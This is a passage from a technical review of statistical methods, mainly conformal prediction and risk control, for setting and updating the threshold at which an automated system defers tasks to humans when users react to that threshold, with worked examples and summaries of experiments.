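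In practice, there are usually too many orders and the density is unknown. If the relation between input and correct answer stays the same, the probabilities of the answers cancel out, and the operator needs only the probability of each input given the earlier data. But 100 initial tasks followed by five rounds of one task each would still require about 11.6 billion combinations. Prinster and colleagues therefore use only the most recent rounds. Using two rounds reduces the number to about 11,000, but the exact guarantee no longer applies.

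They tested the approximation on programs that repeatedly chose their own data:

- In one protein design task, they started with 32 labelled proteins and ran five rounds of design, repeating the experiment 1,000 times. Weights based on two rounds kept coverage at the target throughout. Weights based on one round fell short in rounds two to four.
- In another version, a neural network designed proteins over ten rounds, starting with 32 proteins for training and 32 for calibration. Weights based on three or four rounds kept coverage at the target, but some of the intervals were infinitely wide.
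- In active learning, where a program chooses which examples to have labelled, they ran 70 rounds and repeated the experiment 350 times. Weights based on three rounds maintained coverage on all datasets, while the simpler methods lost it. One of those was adaptive conformal inference, which adjusts the error level after each hit or miss.

In these experiments, the program itself drew each new input, with probabilities it could calculate. The operator of a deference system would need to know how likely users are to send each kind of task at each threshold, and users don't provide those probabilities.

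Prinster and colleagues also found that limiting how far the program could move from its earlier choices kept the intervals finite without losing coverage.

### Using a guarantee to choose a policy

The methods so far assess a policy (a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation) that someone has already chosen. An operator may instead want to use these methods to choose a policy. Estimating the risk of many candidates from old data and picking the most useful one that looks safe favours candidates whose risk the data happen to underestimate.

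Suppose 20 candidates all have a true risk of 0.12, and the estimates have a standard error of 0.02. Each candidate has about a 16% chance of appearing to meet a limit of 0.10. If the errors are independent, there is a 97% chance that at least one candidate appears safe, although none is. Estimates from the same data usually have correlated errors, which reduces the bias but doesn't remove it.

Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, make the choice itself part of the calibration. They start from a safe policy, π₀, whose risk is known to be within the limit, and a new policy, π₁, which may perform better but is untested. They combine the two by giving each action a probability proportional to

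min(π₁, β × π₀).

The number β limits how much more probable an action can be under the combined policy than under the safe policy, before the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. As β increases, the combined policy shifts from the safe policy to the new one.

Suppose the safe agent acts in 10% of doubtful cases and asks a human in the rest, while the new agent acts in 80%. With β = 1, the formula gives 0.1 for acting and 0.2 for asking, so the combined agent acts in a third of these cases. If acting is wrong 45% of the time and the limit is 0.10, the agent may act in only 22% of them, which means lowering β to 0.57.

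The method finds β by starting at the safe end and moving up. At each value it reweights the old losses by the ratio of the action probabilities, adds a worst-case allowance for the next action, and stops before the estimated risk first exceeds the limit. The expected loss of the resulting policy is at most

α + max(α, B − α) × ε,

where B is the largest possible loss. The number ε measures how much, in relative terms, β would change on average if one calibration point were replaced. With α = 0.10, B = 1 and ε = 0.02, the bound is 0.118. It assumes exact weights, but computing these takes too long in practice, so the software approximates them by treating the earlier policies as a single mixture.

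The program can carry out the combined policy using rejection sampling. It draws an action from the new policy, accepts it with probability min(1, β × π₀/π₁), and draws again if it rejects it. In the example, the program always accepts a decision to ask and accepts a decision to act about 7% of the time, so it needs about four draws per case. This way, the program never has to calculate the rescaled probabilities, which would be impossible for actions such as writing a long text.

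### Losses that rise and fall

Prinster and colleagues also extend conformal risk control to losses that don't always fall as the threshold becomes stricter. Then the smallest threshold that meets the limit on the calibration data may do so only by chance. The extended method instead uses the smallest threshold for which every stricter threshold also meets the limit. The guarantee again includes an extra term, which is small if the loss changes gradually with the threshold and replacing one data point hardly changes the chosen threshold.

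This matters for deference because the users' response can make the risk rise over some ranges of λ and fall over others. In the earlier example with h = λ, the risk exceeds the limit between λ = 0.180 and 0.695. Even if the operator knew exactly how users respond, the extended method would stop at 0.695 before reaching the optimal threshold, λ = 0.

The researchers tested this extension on medical questions. GPT-3.5-Turbo had written the answers, GPT-4o had split them into separate claims, and the system removed claims with low confidence scores. The loss was the share of remaining claims that were false. A stricter cutoff can raise this share. For example, if one of three claims is false, removing a true one raises the share from a third to a half. The method kept the average share at or below the limit over 25 random data splits, for limits from 0.5% to 10%. It also kept at least as many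 true claims as the two alternatives, and often many more.

Two other experiments tested the full method for choosing policies:

- In active learning on three datasets, about robot arms, wing noise and medical spending, the limit on choosing unsuitable records was 20%. The method met it while the model's predictions improved. In some cases they became more accurate than without a limit, perhaps because the program spent less effort on unsuitable records.
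- In a simulated version of biological sequence design, a small language model proposed sequences over 20 rounds. Without control, over 80% of its proposals soon broke the rules for a valid sequence. The method kept this share within the chosen limit. Performance was slightly better than without control when the limit was above 60%, which is far looser than most operators of a deference system would accept.

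### Does this fit a deference threshold?

Prinster and colleagues assume that the environment is stationary and the distribution of situations is fixed, so the only change comes from the agent's own action probabilities. In a deference system, both what the agent does with a task and which tasks it receives can change. The agent's designers know how it will act at a new threshold, but not what users will send.

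The known part helps little with single-step tasks. If every task eventually gets a correct answer, the operator can already calculate the loss at any threshold on the same tasks without weighting the actions, and this calculation omits only the change in routing.

Suppose a cautious system has λ = 0.9, and users withdraw hard tasks as deference rises, so that the share of hard tasks is h = 0.6 − 0.5λ. Only 15% of its tasks are then hard, and it would be wrong on 11% of all tasks if it acted on every one. An operator who assumes this mix is fixed would calculate that the system can act on 91% of tasks and stay within the risk limit. When the operator makes this change, hard tasks rise to 55% of the total. The risk becomes 0.247, about two and a half times the limit, even though the operator knew the agent's action probabilities exactly.

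Limiting β would keep the agent's behaviour from changing too much in one update. It wouldn't limit how strongly users respond, so a guarantee at each update would need an extra margin for their response.

Reweighting fits better when an agent changes its own situation partway through a task, as a robot arm does. The probability of a sequence of steps depends on the agent's choices and on how the world responds to them. If the world responds to each action as it did before, the probabilities of those responses cancel when the operator divides the sequence's probability under the new policy by its probability under the old one. The weight is then the product of the new-to-old probability ratios for the agent's choices.

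Reweighting quickly becomes unreliable as tasks get longer, because each task's weight is the product of the ratios of new to old probabilities for the agent's choices at each step. For example, if the agent used to act with probability 0.5 at each doubtful step and now acts with probability 0.6, 1,000 recorded tasks have an effective sample size of about 460 when each task has 20 doubtful steps, and about 20 when each has 100.

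A strict threshold also leaves no record of what happens when the agent acts above the cutoff, because it always asks there. To get that record, the operator would have to let the agent act in some randomly chosen cases above the cutoff, and some of those actions would be mistakes. The responses also stop cancelling if other people or vehicles learn that the agent has changed and begin to treat it differently.

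An operator could use weights for routing too, but would first have to estimate h(λ) by experiment. Prinster and colleagues suggest monitoring for changes in the situations an agent encounters, then recalibrating or accepting some loss of the guarantee.

### When the correct answers shift too

Reweighting changes how much each kind of task counts, but not the error rate within each kind. Suppose hard tasks rise from 20% to 60% of the inputs, and the system's error rate on them rises from 45% to 60% because the correct answers have changed. The reweighted old data still gives an overall error rate of 29%, while the true rate is now 38%. The resulting threshold of 0.655 has a risk of 0.131 instead of 0.10.

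Prinster and colleagues' general theorem covers this case in principle. But the probabilities of the answers no longer cancel, so the operator would have to know how those probabilities had changed.

The operator therefore needs new labels, and can check whether reweighting is still valid by comparing the old and new error rates for similar tasks. With 20 old and 60 new hard tasks, the difference of 15 percentage points has a standard error of about 13, so chance could easily explain it. With ten times as many tasks, the standard error falls to about 4, and the same difference would be unlikely to arise by chance. If the error rate has changed, the operator should discard the old labels for hard tasks, since giving them a weight of 3 only increases the influence of outdated answers.

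## Can a threshold stay within its error limit at every update?

A deference threshold can stay within its error limit at every update if the operator starts from a safe setting and knows an upper bound on how strongly users could respond to a change. The operator can then keep each change small enough that even the worst response would leave the risk within the limit, without having to predict the actual response.

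### Lowering λ from full deference

Li and colleagues apply this idea in a method called performative risk control. It starts from a threshold so cautious that the loss is zero. In a deference system this is λ = 1, where humans handle every task. Each round then has five steps:

1. Run the current threshold and collect n labelled tasks.
2. For each lower candidate threshold, calculate the average loss it would have had on these tasks.
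3. Add a sampling margin c, in case the tasks happened to be easier than usual.
4. Add τ times the distance between the current threshold and the candidate, to cover the users' response.
5. Deploy the lowest candidate whose total is at most α, the error limit. If there is none, keep the current threshold.

Suppose the limit is 0.30, the sampling margin is 0.03 and τ is 1. The operator is running λ = 0.6 and considers 0.5, which would have had an average loss of 0.12 on the latest tasks. The total is

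0.12 + 0.03 + 1 × 0.1 = 0.25.

This is within the limit, so the operator can move to 0.5, and even a little further, until the total reaches 0.30.

The safety number τ must be at least as large as the sensitivity, which is the most that the average loss at any fixed threshold can change when the deployed threshold moves by one unit. If the sensitivity is at most 1, moving the deployed threshold from 0.6 to 0.5 can raise that loss by at most 0.1. The true loss of the new threshold is very likely at most 0.15 on the old mix of tasks, and therefore at most 0.25 on the new mix.

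In the running example, the sensitivity is 0.4 times the largest change in the share of hard tasks per unit of λ. For the strongly reacting users, with h = 1.2 − 1.5λ, it is 0.6. Full recalibration never settled for these users, and damped updates first produced rounds with risks of 0.450 and 0.181. An operator with a limit of 0.10 who uses performative risk control with τ = 0.6, and has enough data to ignore the sampling margin, gets the following sequence.

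| Round | λ | Share of hard tasks | Realised risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.846 | 0 | 0.008 |
| 2 | 0.704 | 0.144 | 0.032 |
| 3 | 0.608 | 0.288 | 0.065 |
| 4 | 0.562 | 0.357 | 0.085 |
| 5 | 0.542 | 0.387 | 0.094 |

The threshold approaches the stable value of 0.529 from above, and the risk never exceeds the limit. In rounds 0 and 1 the operator sees no hard tasks. Reweighting would fail on such data, but here τ already allows for the hard tasks that might return. As a result, humans do far more of the work in the early rounds than they need to later.

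### When to stop

The steps get shorter as the risk nears the limit, so the operator needs a rule for stopping. The operator chooses Δα, the furthest that the final risk may fall below the limit, and stops after the first step shorter than

(Δα − 2c) / (2τ).

With c = 0.03, τ = 1 and Δα = 0.10, every step before the last is at least 0.02 long, so the process ends within 50 rounds.

Li and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, three guarantees hold together:

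- Each new threshold meets the limit on the mix of tasks that the previous threshold produced.
- Each threshold also meets the limit on the mix it produces itself.
- If the operator makes at least one update, the final risk is no lower than α − Δα.

The third guarantee rules out needless caution. At the last update, the estimated loss, the sampling margin c and the allowance for the users' response (τ times the step) added up to α. The true loss on the old tasks could be lower than the estimate by up to c, and the users' response could lower it by up to τ times the step. The final risk is therefore at least α minus twice the margin and twice the allowance, which in the example is 0.30 − 0.06 − 0.04 = 0.20.

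Protecting every round takes more data than protecting one. The method divides the permitted failure probability δ among all possible rounds, which widens the sampling margin in each. With 2,000 tasks per round and δ = 0.1, the simplest margin, from Hoeffding's inequality, is 0.027 for a single round and 0.044 for each of 100 rounds. The larger margin is nearly half of a 0.10 error limit. Using the normal approximation instead would reduce it to about 0.022. If there are too few data for any stopping distance to work, the method stays at full deference.

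A system can end with a risk close to the limit and still defer more than it needs to. In the earlier example where users withdraw easy tasks, with h = λ, an operator who starts at λ = 1 and follows this method ends near λ = 0.695. All three guarantees hold, but a system that never deferred would also meet the limit.

### Automatic approval of credit applications

Li and colleagues tested the method on a public dataset of borrowers. A model estimates each applicant's probability of a serious delinquency. The system approves low-risk applications automatically and sends the rest to human review. A higher λ sends more applications to review. The loss is 1 if the system approves someone who turns out to be delinquent, and 0 otherwise.

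In the researchers' simulation, applicants who could get automatic approval by lowering their predicted risk by 0.3 did so, without becoming any more likely to repay. A small change in λ then affects only applicants in a narrow band of predicted risk. The researchers multiplied the share of delinquent applicants, 0.432, by the highest density of predictions among them, 3.20, and got a sensitivity of at most 1.38.

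The simulation used 2,000 applications per round, a limit of 0.3, a Δα of 0.082 and a permitted failure rate of 10%. A run counted as a failure if its final risk was outside the range from 0.218 to 0.3. With τ at 1 or 2, almost no runs failed. The method still worked at τ = 0.5, and the failure rate passed 10% somewhere between 0.5 and 0.2. So the calculated sensitivity was at least two and a half times what this simulation required. Larger values of τ gave shorter steps and more rounds.

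The limit in this experiment was loose. Approving everyone would have carried a risk of about 0.43, so a system at the limit automatically approves roughly 70% of delinquent applicants. The researchers had also rebalanced the data, because delinquency is so rare in the original data that the average loss is close to zero.

For the original, unbalanced data, the researchers limited the average loss among the worst 10% of cases. Only 6.4% of applicants were delinquent, and each delinquency caused a random loss between 0 and 1. This lower share of delinquencies reduced the sensitivity to 0.205, but averaging over only a tenth of cases can magnify a shift tenfold, so τ had to be at least 2.05. With a limit of 0.25 and a Δα of 0.12, they needed 10,000 applications per round. The final risks stayed well within this range.

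This variant helps an operator when some mistakes are more serious than others. If every wrong action counts as a loss of 1, the average loss over the worst 10% of tasks is simply ten times the average loss over all tasks, up to a maximum of 1.

### A safety radius that can shrink and grow

Performative risk control can only lower λ, but a method for planning a vehicle's path can also move back towards caution. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* describes a car that predicts a pedestrian's path and keeps outside a tube of radius r around it. The radius affects how the car drives, which affects how the pedestrian walks, which in turn determines how large the radius needs to be. Binny and Dixit's planner deals with the same circular dependence, but their theorem covers only where the process ends up.

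The car starts with a radius known to be safe and makes many trips with it. From these trips the operator calculates q, the radius that would have contained the pedestrian's path often enough. The next radius has to cover q plus κ times the change in radius. The number κ is the product of two bounds: how much the car's plan changes per unit of radius, and how far the pedestrian's path moves per unit change in the plan. It is therefore an upper bound on the size of the loop gain. Solving for the smallest sufficient radius gives two rules:

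- If q is at most r, shrink the radius to (q + κr) / (1 + κ).
- If q is larger than r, expand it to (q − κr) / (1 − κ). This requires κ to be below 1.

The shrinking rule is a damped update that covers 1/(1 + κ) of the gap between r and q. The expanding rule overshoots q because a larger radius may itself make the pedestrian harder to predict. With κ = 0.6, shrinking covers 62.5% of the gap and expanding covers 250%.

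In a simulation with quadcopters, the first radius was 8 metres and q was about 1.31 metres. With κ = 0.6, the next radius was

(1.31 + 0.6 × 8) / 1.6 = 3.82 metres.

Recalibrating without regard to the response would have cut the radius straight to 1.31 metres.

The guarantee applies separately to each episode, a batch of trips that use the same radius. With 95% confidence in the calibration data, at least 90% of trips are safe, provided that the planner can find a route outside the tube. If each episode has a 5% chance of bad calibration, the guarantee ensures only a 36% chance that 20 episodes all meet the target. Li and colleagues' guarantee instead covers all rounds at once.

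The paper proves convergence only if κ is below 1/3. Apart from sampling error, an expanding update multiplies the distance from the stable radius by at most 2κ/(1 − κ), which is below 1 only when κ is below 1/3. For a shrinking update, the factor is 2κ/(1 + κ), which is below 1 whenever κ is below 1. This may explain why the quadcopter's radius fell steadily to about 1.02 metres in five updates, even though κ was 0.6.

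The quadcopters avoided every collision under all the rules tested, including those that didn't account for the response. The surrounding quadcopters had learned to keep clear of others, so this simulation can't show whether the extra caution prevents accidents.

The simulation of a car and a pedestrian was a harder test. The pedestrian moved away from the car, more strongly at close range, but the predictor ignored this reaction. The researchers compared the methods at a 90% target, with 1,000 trips per episode:

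- With the shrinking and expanding rules, the radius fell to about 0.78, and the tubes met their coverage target throughout.
- With naive recalibration, which set each new radius to q, the tubes contained almost none of the pedestrian's paths in the early episodes. Coverage recovered once the radius settled.
- With a single calibration, the radius was about 0.54, and coverage fell to nearly zero.

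The naive approach probably fails because data from cautious driving makes the operator overconfident. A car that keeps far away hardly disturbs the pedestrian, so the prediction errors are small and the operator cuts the tube's radius too far. The car then drives closer, and the pedestrian swerves. If the pedestrian leaves the tube, the car won't necessarily hit them, but the planner can no longer guarantee that the car will keep its distance.

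Cherenson and Panagou extended the approach to teams of robots. Robots on the same mission influence one another, so their errors are not independent. The method therefore gives each type of robot a single score per mission, such as the fourth-lowest error among five robots, and calibrates on those scores. Each type has its own margin, but the allowance for the response depends on how much all the margins change. If no combination of margins satisfies the conditions, the robots return to the initial safe margins.

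In simulated formation flying and driving, this method kept coverage above the 90% target. With a version that did not account for the response, coverage fell below the target, and more robots hit obstacles after the first update. The protection made the updates slow. The sensitivity numbers were 9.4 for ground vehicles and 10.3 for aircraft, so an update could close at most about a tenth of the gap between a margin and its measured quantile.

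### Calibrating against the worst plausible response

An operator can also skip the gradual updates and prepare for the worst response from the start. Csillag, Struchiner and Goedert (2024), in *Strategic Conformal Prediction*, study people who change their inputs to influence a prediction, such as spammers who rewrite emails to get past a filter. The operator lists the plausible changes, applies each one to every calibration example, and keeps the highest score for each example. If an email's true label scores 0.3 originally, 0.5 after light rewriting and 0.8 after heavy rewriting, the operator records 0.8. The operator calculates the cutoff from these worst-case scores in the usual way. With a 90% target, there is at least a 90% probability that the prediction set contains the true answer under every change on the list.

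The tests used data on student dropout, spam and online shopping, with two kinds of simulated response. With normally trained models, ordinary calibration had coverage of 15% to 57% across all the responses considered, while the strategic method had 87% to 92%. Retraining the models to expect such responses raised ordinary calibration's coverage to between 40% and 76%, which was still too low.

Staying within the error limit makes the prediction sets larger. In one of the spam tests, the average set grew by 1.06 answers, although an email can only be spam or not spam. At least a fifth of the sets must therefore have contained both answers, and a system that acts only on single-answer sets would send those emails to a human. With the retrained model, the average set grew by 0.38 answers.

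The method assumes that the correct answer stays the same when a person changes an input. This fits users who reword a deferred task until the system accepts it. It fits routing less well, because users who change their routing send a different task with a different answer. The closest equivalent for routing is to set λ for the worst plausible mix of tasks. If the operator in the running example is right that at most half the tasks will ever be hard, λ = 0.6 keeps the risk within 0.10 however users route their tasks. But if the share of hard tasks stays at 20%, humans get 600 of every 1,000 tasks when 231 would have been enough. An operator using a gradual method could detect this and relax the threshold.

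The list of changes also can't depend on the cutoff the operator chooses. Csillag and colleagues suggest including the responses to every possible cutoff. This restores the guarantee but makes the cutoff more cautious than necessary, because it must also protect against responses to cutoffs that nobody will use.

### When the bound is wrong

All these methods require the operator to bound the response before seeing it, whether with τ, κ or a list of plausible changes. If the bound is too low, the operator can exceed the error limit without the calculation showing it.

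The strongly reacting users show how large the excess can be. With a limit of 0.10 and unlimited data, performative risk control ends at the following thresholds.

| τ | Final λ | Final risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.529 | 0.100 |
| 0.3 | 0.529 | 0.100 |
| 0.2 | 0.514 | 0.108 |
| 0.1 | 0.333 | 0.220 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.450 |

A τ of 0.3 is still safe despite the sensitivity of 0.6, because that figure applies to a system that acts on every task. Near λ = 0.529 the system acts on fewer than half of them, so a change in the mix has less than half the effect. A low τ may have worked in the credit experiment for a similar reason. If τ is below about 0.28, however, this reduction is not enough to keep the risk within the limit.

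Since the method never raises λ, the excess lasts. An operator should check the realised risk after each update and return to the previous threshold if the risk is too high. This limits the damage to one round if users also return to their earlier behaviour.

A bound that is too high adds delay and human work. With τ = 1.2, the same operator needs six updates instead of three to lower λ to about 0.61.

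Strategic conformal prediction degrades in a similar way. Csillag and colleagues simulated people who make a series of small changes, each time picking the best of several random options. Coverage held when people made fewer changes than the operator had planned for, but generally failed when they made more, unless the operator had planned for so many that further changes made little difference. A theoretical bound also limits the loss of coverage, based on how much the real response overlaps with the closest one on the list. The bound is useful only if responses contain some randomness. If they are all deterministic, even a tiny mismatch everywhere leaves no overlap, and the bound allows coverage to fall to zero.

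Calculating a bound on κ from first principles may not help, because the formula for the car and pedestrian can grow exponentially with the number of time steps. The paper suggests estimating κ instead, by trying a range of radii and measuring the steepest change in behaviour between them. The chance that this estimate is wrong reduces the confidence in the safety guarantee. The trials would also have to include small radii before the operator knows whether they are safe. A simulator could avoid the danger if it reproduced people's reactions well enough. The operator of a deference system could try low thresholds on a small group of users, which would confine the errors to that group.

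### Do users respond smoothly enough?

A bound such as τ exists only if a small change in λ has a small effect. In the earlier company example, staff stop sending most hard tasks once the assistant defers at least half the time. If an operator starts at full deference with τ = 0.6, the first four updates give thresholds of 0.855, 0.729, 0.619 and 0.524, and the risk at each is well within the limit of 0.10. The fifth update lowers λ to 0.441, so the hard tasks return all at once and the risk jumps from 0.043 to 0.162. A larger τ would only delay this, unless the stopping rule happened to end the process while λ was still above 0.5.

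A group of independent users may respond more smoothly than any one of them. If staff members' personal cutoffs were spread evenly between λ = 0.3 and λ = 0.7, the share of hard tasks would fall gradually from 0.6 to 0.1 over that range. The sensitivity would be 0.5, and τ = 0.6 would be enough. But company instructions, shared advice or a visible change in the product could make many users switch together. None of these methods has been tested on real users' routing, so it is unclear whether users more often switch gradually or together.

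Even a smooth user response can break the guarantee if it is delayed. Suppose the strongly reacting users respond to each threshold one round after the operator deploys it. The operator uses the correct τ of 0.6 but recalibrates every round, on tasks that still reflect the previous threshold. The process then ends at λ = 0.489, and the risk is 0.121 once users have responded to that threshold.

The operator can avoid this by waiting after each update until users have adjusted. Waiting is safer here than with ordinary recalibration because the new threshold meets the limit on both the old mix of tasks and the new one. If users move gradually from one mix to the other, the risk stays within the limit throughout.

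## What do continuous threshold updates guarantee when inputs react?

An operator who adjusts the threshold after every task can keep the long-run average error near the limit without knowing how strongly users respond. But the guarantee covers only that average, so the risk can stay above the limit for long stretches.

### Adding up the updates

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, developed this approach for prediction sets. If a set misses the true answer, the next one gets slightly larger, and otherwise it gets slightly smaller. The same rule for a deference threshold is

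next λ = λ + η(ℓ − α),

where ℓ is 1 if the system just acted wrongly and 0 otherwise, α is the error limit, and η is the step size. With α = 0.10 and η = 0.005, a wrong action raises λ by 0.0045 and any other result lowers it by 0.0005. One error in ten tasks therefore leaves λ where it was.

Over T tasks, these changes add up to

λ_end − λ_start = η × (number of errors − αT).

Dividing by ηT gives

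average loss = α + (λ_end − λ_start) / (ηT).

The threshold can't rise far above 1, because at λ = 1 the system defers everything and makes no errors, which lowers λ again. λ_end is therefore at most 1 + η. If the operator starts at λ = 0 with η = 0.005, the system makes at most 201 errors more than the limit allows. The average error could still be 30% after 1,000 tasks, but only about 12% after 10,000. If the operator starts at full deference, the system makes at most one error more than the limit allows.

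This argument doesn't depend on where the tasks come from. Users could look up the current threshold and send the hardest tasks they can find, and the sum would still hold, because each error raises λ. Mahrous and Di Pietro prove that when feedback is strong enough, no method can guarantee informative prediction sets at a stable point, but even feedback that strong doesn't affect this average.

Gibbs and Candès tested their method on forecasts of stock market volatility, with a coverage target of 90%. A method with a fixed error level failed to cover the volatility of the US mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive method stayed close to the target. The test used historical prices, so the data changed over time but couldn't react to the forecasts.

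A deference threshold λ can drift below 0, because a system that never defers may still make fewer errors than the limit allows. Prediction sets don't have this weakness, because an empty set always misses, which stops the sets from shrinking indefinitely. Suppose users send only easy tasks for a while, and the system gets 5% of them wrong. After 10,000 tasks, λ has fallen from 0 to −2.5. If users then switch to hard tasks, the system acts on about 1,400 of them, with a 45% error rate, before λ returns to 0. The overall average still meets the limit, because the easy tasks left room for these errors. The operator can prevent this by never letting λ fall below 0. The limit of 201 extra errors then applies to any stretch of tasks, not only one that begins at launch.

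### When full deference is slow or unavailable

*Conformal Decision Theory* (Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2023) applies the same update to decisions, without constructing prediction sets. The operator can adjust any setting that makes decisions more or less cautious, such as how far a robot keeps from people. The guarantee requires a setting cautious enough to bring the average loss within the limit after at most K steps. A moving robot, for example, may need several steps to get out of someone's way. This delay adds at most about K to the total loss. Late labels have a similar effect. If 200 tasks are always waiting for labels, the system may make up to 200 more errors than the earlier bound allows.

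One test of the method used a simulated robot crossing a busy area, with pedestrian movements taken from recorded video. The robot had to keep an average distance of at least two metres from the nearest person. With the smallest step size tested, the average distance was 3.3 metres, but the robot collided with someone because it became cautious too slowly. With larger steps, it avoided collisions and reached its goal in 16 to 17 seconds. A planner that used adaptive prediction sets took 25 to 27 seconds and had collisions. The robot's decisions affected the situations it encountered, but the recorded pedestrians couldn't react to it.

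In another simulation, the method controlled the speed of a conveyor belt. A faster belt brought a robot more items but made it fail to grasp a larger share of them, so changing the speed changed the robot's tasks. Over 1,000 runs, the method kept failures within a 5% limit and performed as well as a controller that knew the right speed in advance. However, the theory guarantees only a low loss and doesn't ensure that the robot does useful work.

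The guarantee also fails if the operator can't defer enough. Suppose reviewers can handle at most 40% of tasks, so λ can't exceed 0.4. For the strongly reacting users from earlier examples, whose share of hard tasks is h = 1.2 − 1.5λ, the risk at λ = 0.4 is 0.174, and further updates can't reduce it.

*When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) has a similar restriction. It uses adaptive conformal inference to decide when a robot should switch to a safer fallback policy. The robot predicts what will happen next with a world model, which is a learned simulator, and the method compares each prediction with what the robot then observes. If the errors grow, the method checks a wider range of possible states and switches to the fallback if the worst of them looks too dangerous. Cao and Bansal cap this range because very distant states may not be physically possible. With the cap, their guarantee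 requires new trips to resemble the calibration trips, which the original method did not require. The guarantee also limits only how often prediction errors fall outside the range, not how often the robot crashes.

In one test, a simulated car entered a slippery area that made it travel 1.5 times as fast as its world model predicted. The method detected the growing errors and steered the car away from an obstacle, while cars with earlier safety filters crashed. Cao and Bansal also report fewer failures in other simulations and on a real robot. These are closed-loop tests, since each intervention changes what the robot encounters next. However, the slippery area didn't depend on how cautiously the car drove, so this test doesn't show how well the method would work when people adapt to it.

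### Which threshold, and how fast?

In the earlier example with strongly reacting users, suppose the operator updates λ once per round, using the average loss over a large batch of tasks and a step size of 0.5.

| Round | λ | Share of hard tasks | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.450 |
| 1 | 0.175 | 0.938 | 0.351 |
| 2 | 0.300 | 0.750 | 0.245 |
| 3 | 0.373 | 0.641 | 0.192 |
| 4 | 0.419 | 0.572 | 0.162 |
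| 5 | 0.450 | 0.525 | 0.143 |
| 10 | 0.512 | 0.432 | 0.109 |

The threshold approaches its stable value of 0.529 from below, so the risk is above the limit in every round. The risk averages 0.202 over the first ten rounds and 0.111 over the first hundred. With full recalibration, the threshold would keep alternating between 0 and 0.778, and the average risk would stay at 0.232.

Small updates settle here because they are damped. Each one moves λ a fraction ηE of the way to T(λ), the threshold that full recalibration would choose. E is the error rate the system would have on its current tasks if it never deferred. In this example, the fraction falls from 22.5% in the first update to about 11% near the stable threshold. Like other damped updates, these can settle a loop with a gain below −1 if the steps are small enough, but they can't settle at a threshold where the gain is above 1.

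As with full recalibration, chance can determine which of several stable thresholds the system reaches. In the earlier example with h = λ, a threshold that starts at 0.17 tends to fall to 0. But if the operator updates after every task with η = 0.005, three errors in the first five tasks would raise λ above 0.180, and from there it would tend to rise to 0.695.

### Does the threshold stop moving?

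A larger step gets λ to the right region sooner but makes it fluctuate more afterwards. The estimates below are for the strongly reacting users, with λ starting at 0, an update after every task, and an immediate response. The last two columns give standard deviations.

| Step size | Tasks until λ reaches 0.5 | Errors beyond the limit before settling | Later variation in λ | Later variation in risk |
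|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 9,900 | 1,060 | 0.007 | 0.003 |
| 0.005 | 990 | 106 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 0.05 | 99 | 11 | 0.07 | 0.03 |

Real users would take longer to notice a change. Large steps could then move λ too far before users respond, which could bring back the swings.

With a constant step, λ never stops moving, even if users stop reacting. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) examines whether a method can settle when the data are stable and still control the average error on any sequence. The number of errors varies by chance even when the threshold is set perfectly. At a risk of 10%, 10,000 tasks would produce 1,000 errors on average, with a standard deviation of 30. To keep the count much closer to 1,000, the operator would have to move the threshold away from its correct value to compensate for good or bad luck.

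Gui and colleagues prove that this conflict arises only when the permitted gap between the average error and the target must shrink faster than 1/√T, in which case accuracy on stable data suffers. Otherwise, a method can stay within the permitted gap on every sequence and still match the accuracy of ordinary conformal prediction on stable data, up to a constant factor. The method that achieves the best possible rate uses ordinary conformal prediction and intervenes only when the error count would otherwise leave the permitted range.

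A simpler option is to shrink the steps over time, although this also makes the system slower to respond when users change. Steps of 0.5/√t, where t is the number of tasks so far, fall to 0.005 after 10,000 tasks and 0.0005 after a million. If users' behaviour then changed enough to require the same increase in λ as in the table, λ would take around 10,000 tasks to adjust.

### Forecasts that stay calibrated

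Instead of adjusting λ directly, an operator could forecast the probability that the system will get each task wrong, and defer when it is high. The forecasts are calibrated if they match how often the system is wrong, so that it errs on, for example, 30% of the tasks with a forecast of 30%. However, the forecasts may themselves influence the outcomes. As Perdomo (2025) recounts in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that such influence makes accurate public economic forecasts generally impossible. In 1954, other researchers proved that calibrated forecasts can exist despite this influence, but they did not show how to find them efficiently.

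Defensive forecasting finds them by correcting past mistakes. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) explains it with a forecaster who predicts yes-or-no outcomes (1 or 0) and keeps a running total, S, of the outcomes minus the forecasts. If S is negative, the past forecasts were too high overall, so the next forecast is 0. Otherwise it is 1. Whatever happens next, the new error is either zero or has the opposite sign to S, unless S is zero. S² therefore grows by at most 1 per round, so after T rounds the average forecast is within 1/√T of the average outcome. As with adaptive conformal inference, this holds even if the outcomes depend on the forecasts. But the rule just repeats the previous outcome, so it is not a good way to forecast individual cases.

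More elaborate versions correct errors separately for many groups of cases and forecast levels. Perdomo shows how to turn such a method into a fixed forecaster. The operator runs it for many rounds while people respond to its forecasts, saves the version used in each round, and then picks one at random for each new case. The resulting forecasts are approximately calibrated within every chosen group, a property called performative multicalibration. The guarantee holds even if outcomes jump when a forecast crosses a cutoff. However, the theorem assumes that forecasts change only the outcomes, not the mix of inputs. If users change how they route cases, the operator would have to keep running the live method, which works for any sequence of inputs.

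### Why calibration is not enough

Calibrated forecasts may not help an operator decide which tasks to defer. In the running example with 20% hard tasks, forecasting a 13% chance of error for every task is calibrated. But the operator can then only defer at random, and must send humans 231 of every 1,000 tasks to meet the limit. If the forecasts were 5% for easy tasks and 45% for hard ones, the operator could meet the same limit by deferring 67 hard tasks.

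An operator also can't tell from calibration whether a different policy would lead to better outcomes. In the example with h = λ, the system's error rate without deference would be 5% on the tasks it receives at λ = 0 and 33% on those it receives at λ = 0.695. Both figures can be accurate, but an operator at the higher threshold can't learn from the 33% that users would bring back easy tasks if the system deferred less.

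Perdomo constructs an extreme case of this problem. The true probability of an event is one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is at most 50%, and one point below it otherwise. A forecaster can be almost perfectly calibrated by randomly choosing between 50% and a slightly higher number. But the average squared error is then about 0.25, the worst possible in this case. Always forecasting 0% or 100% would reduce it to 0.01.

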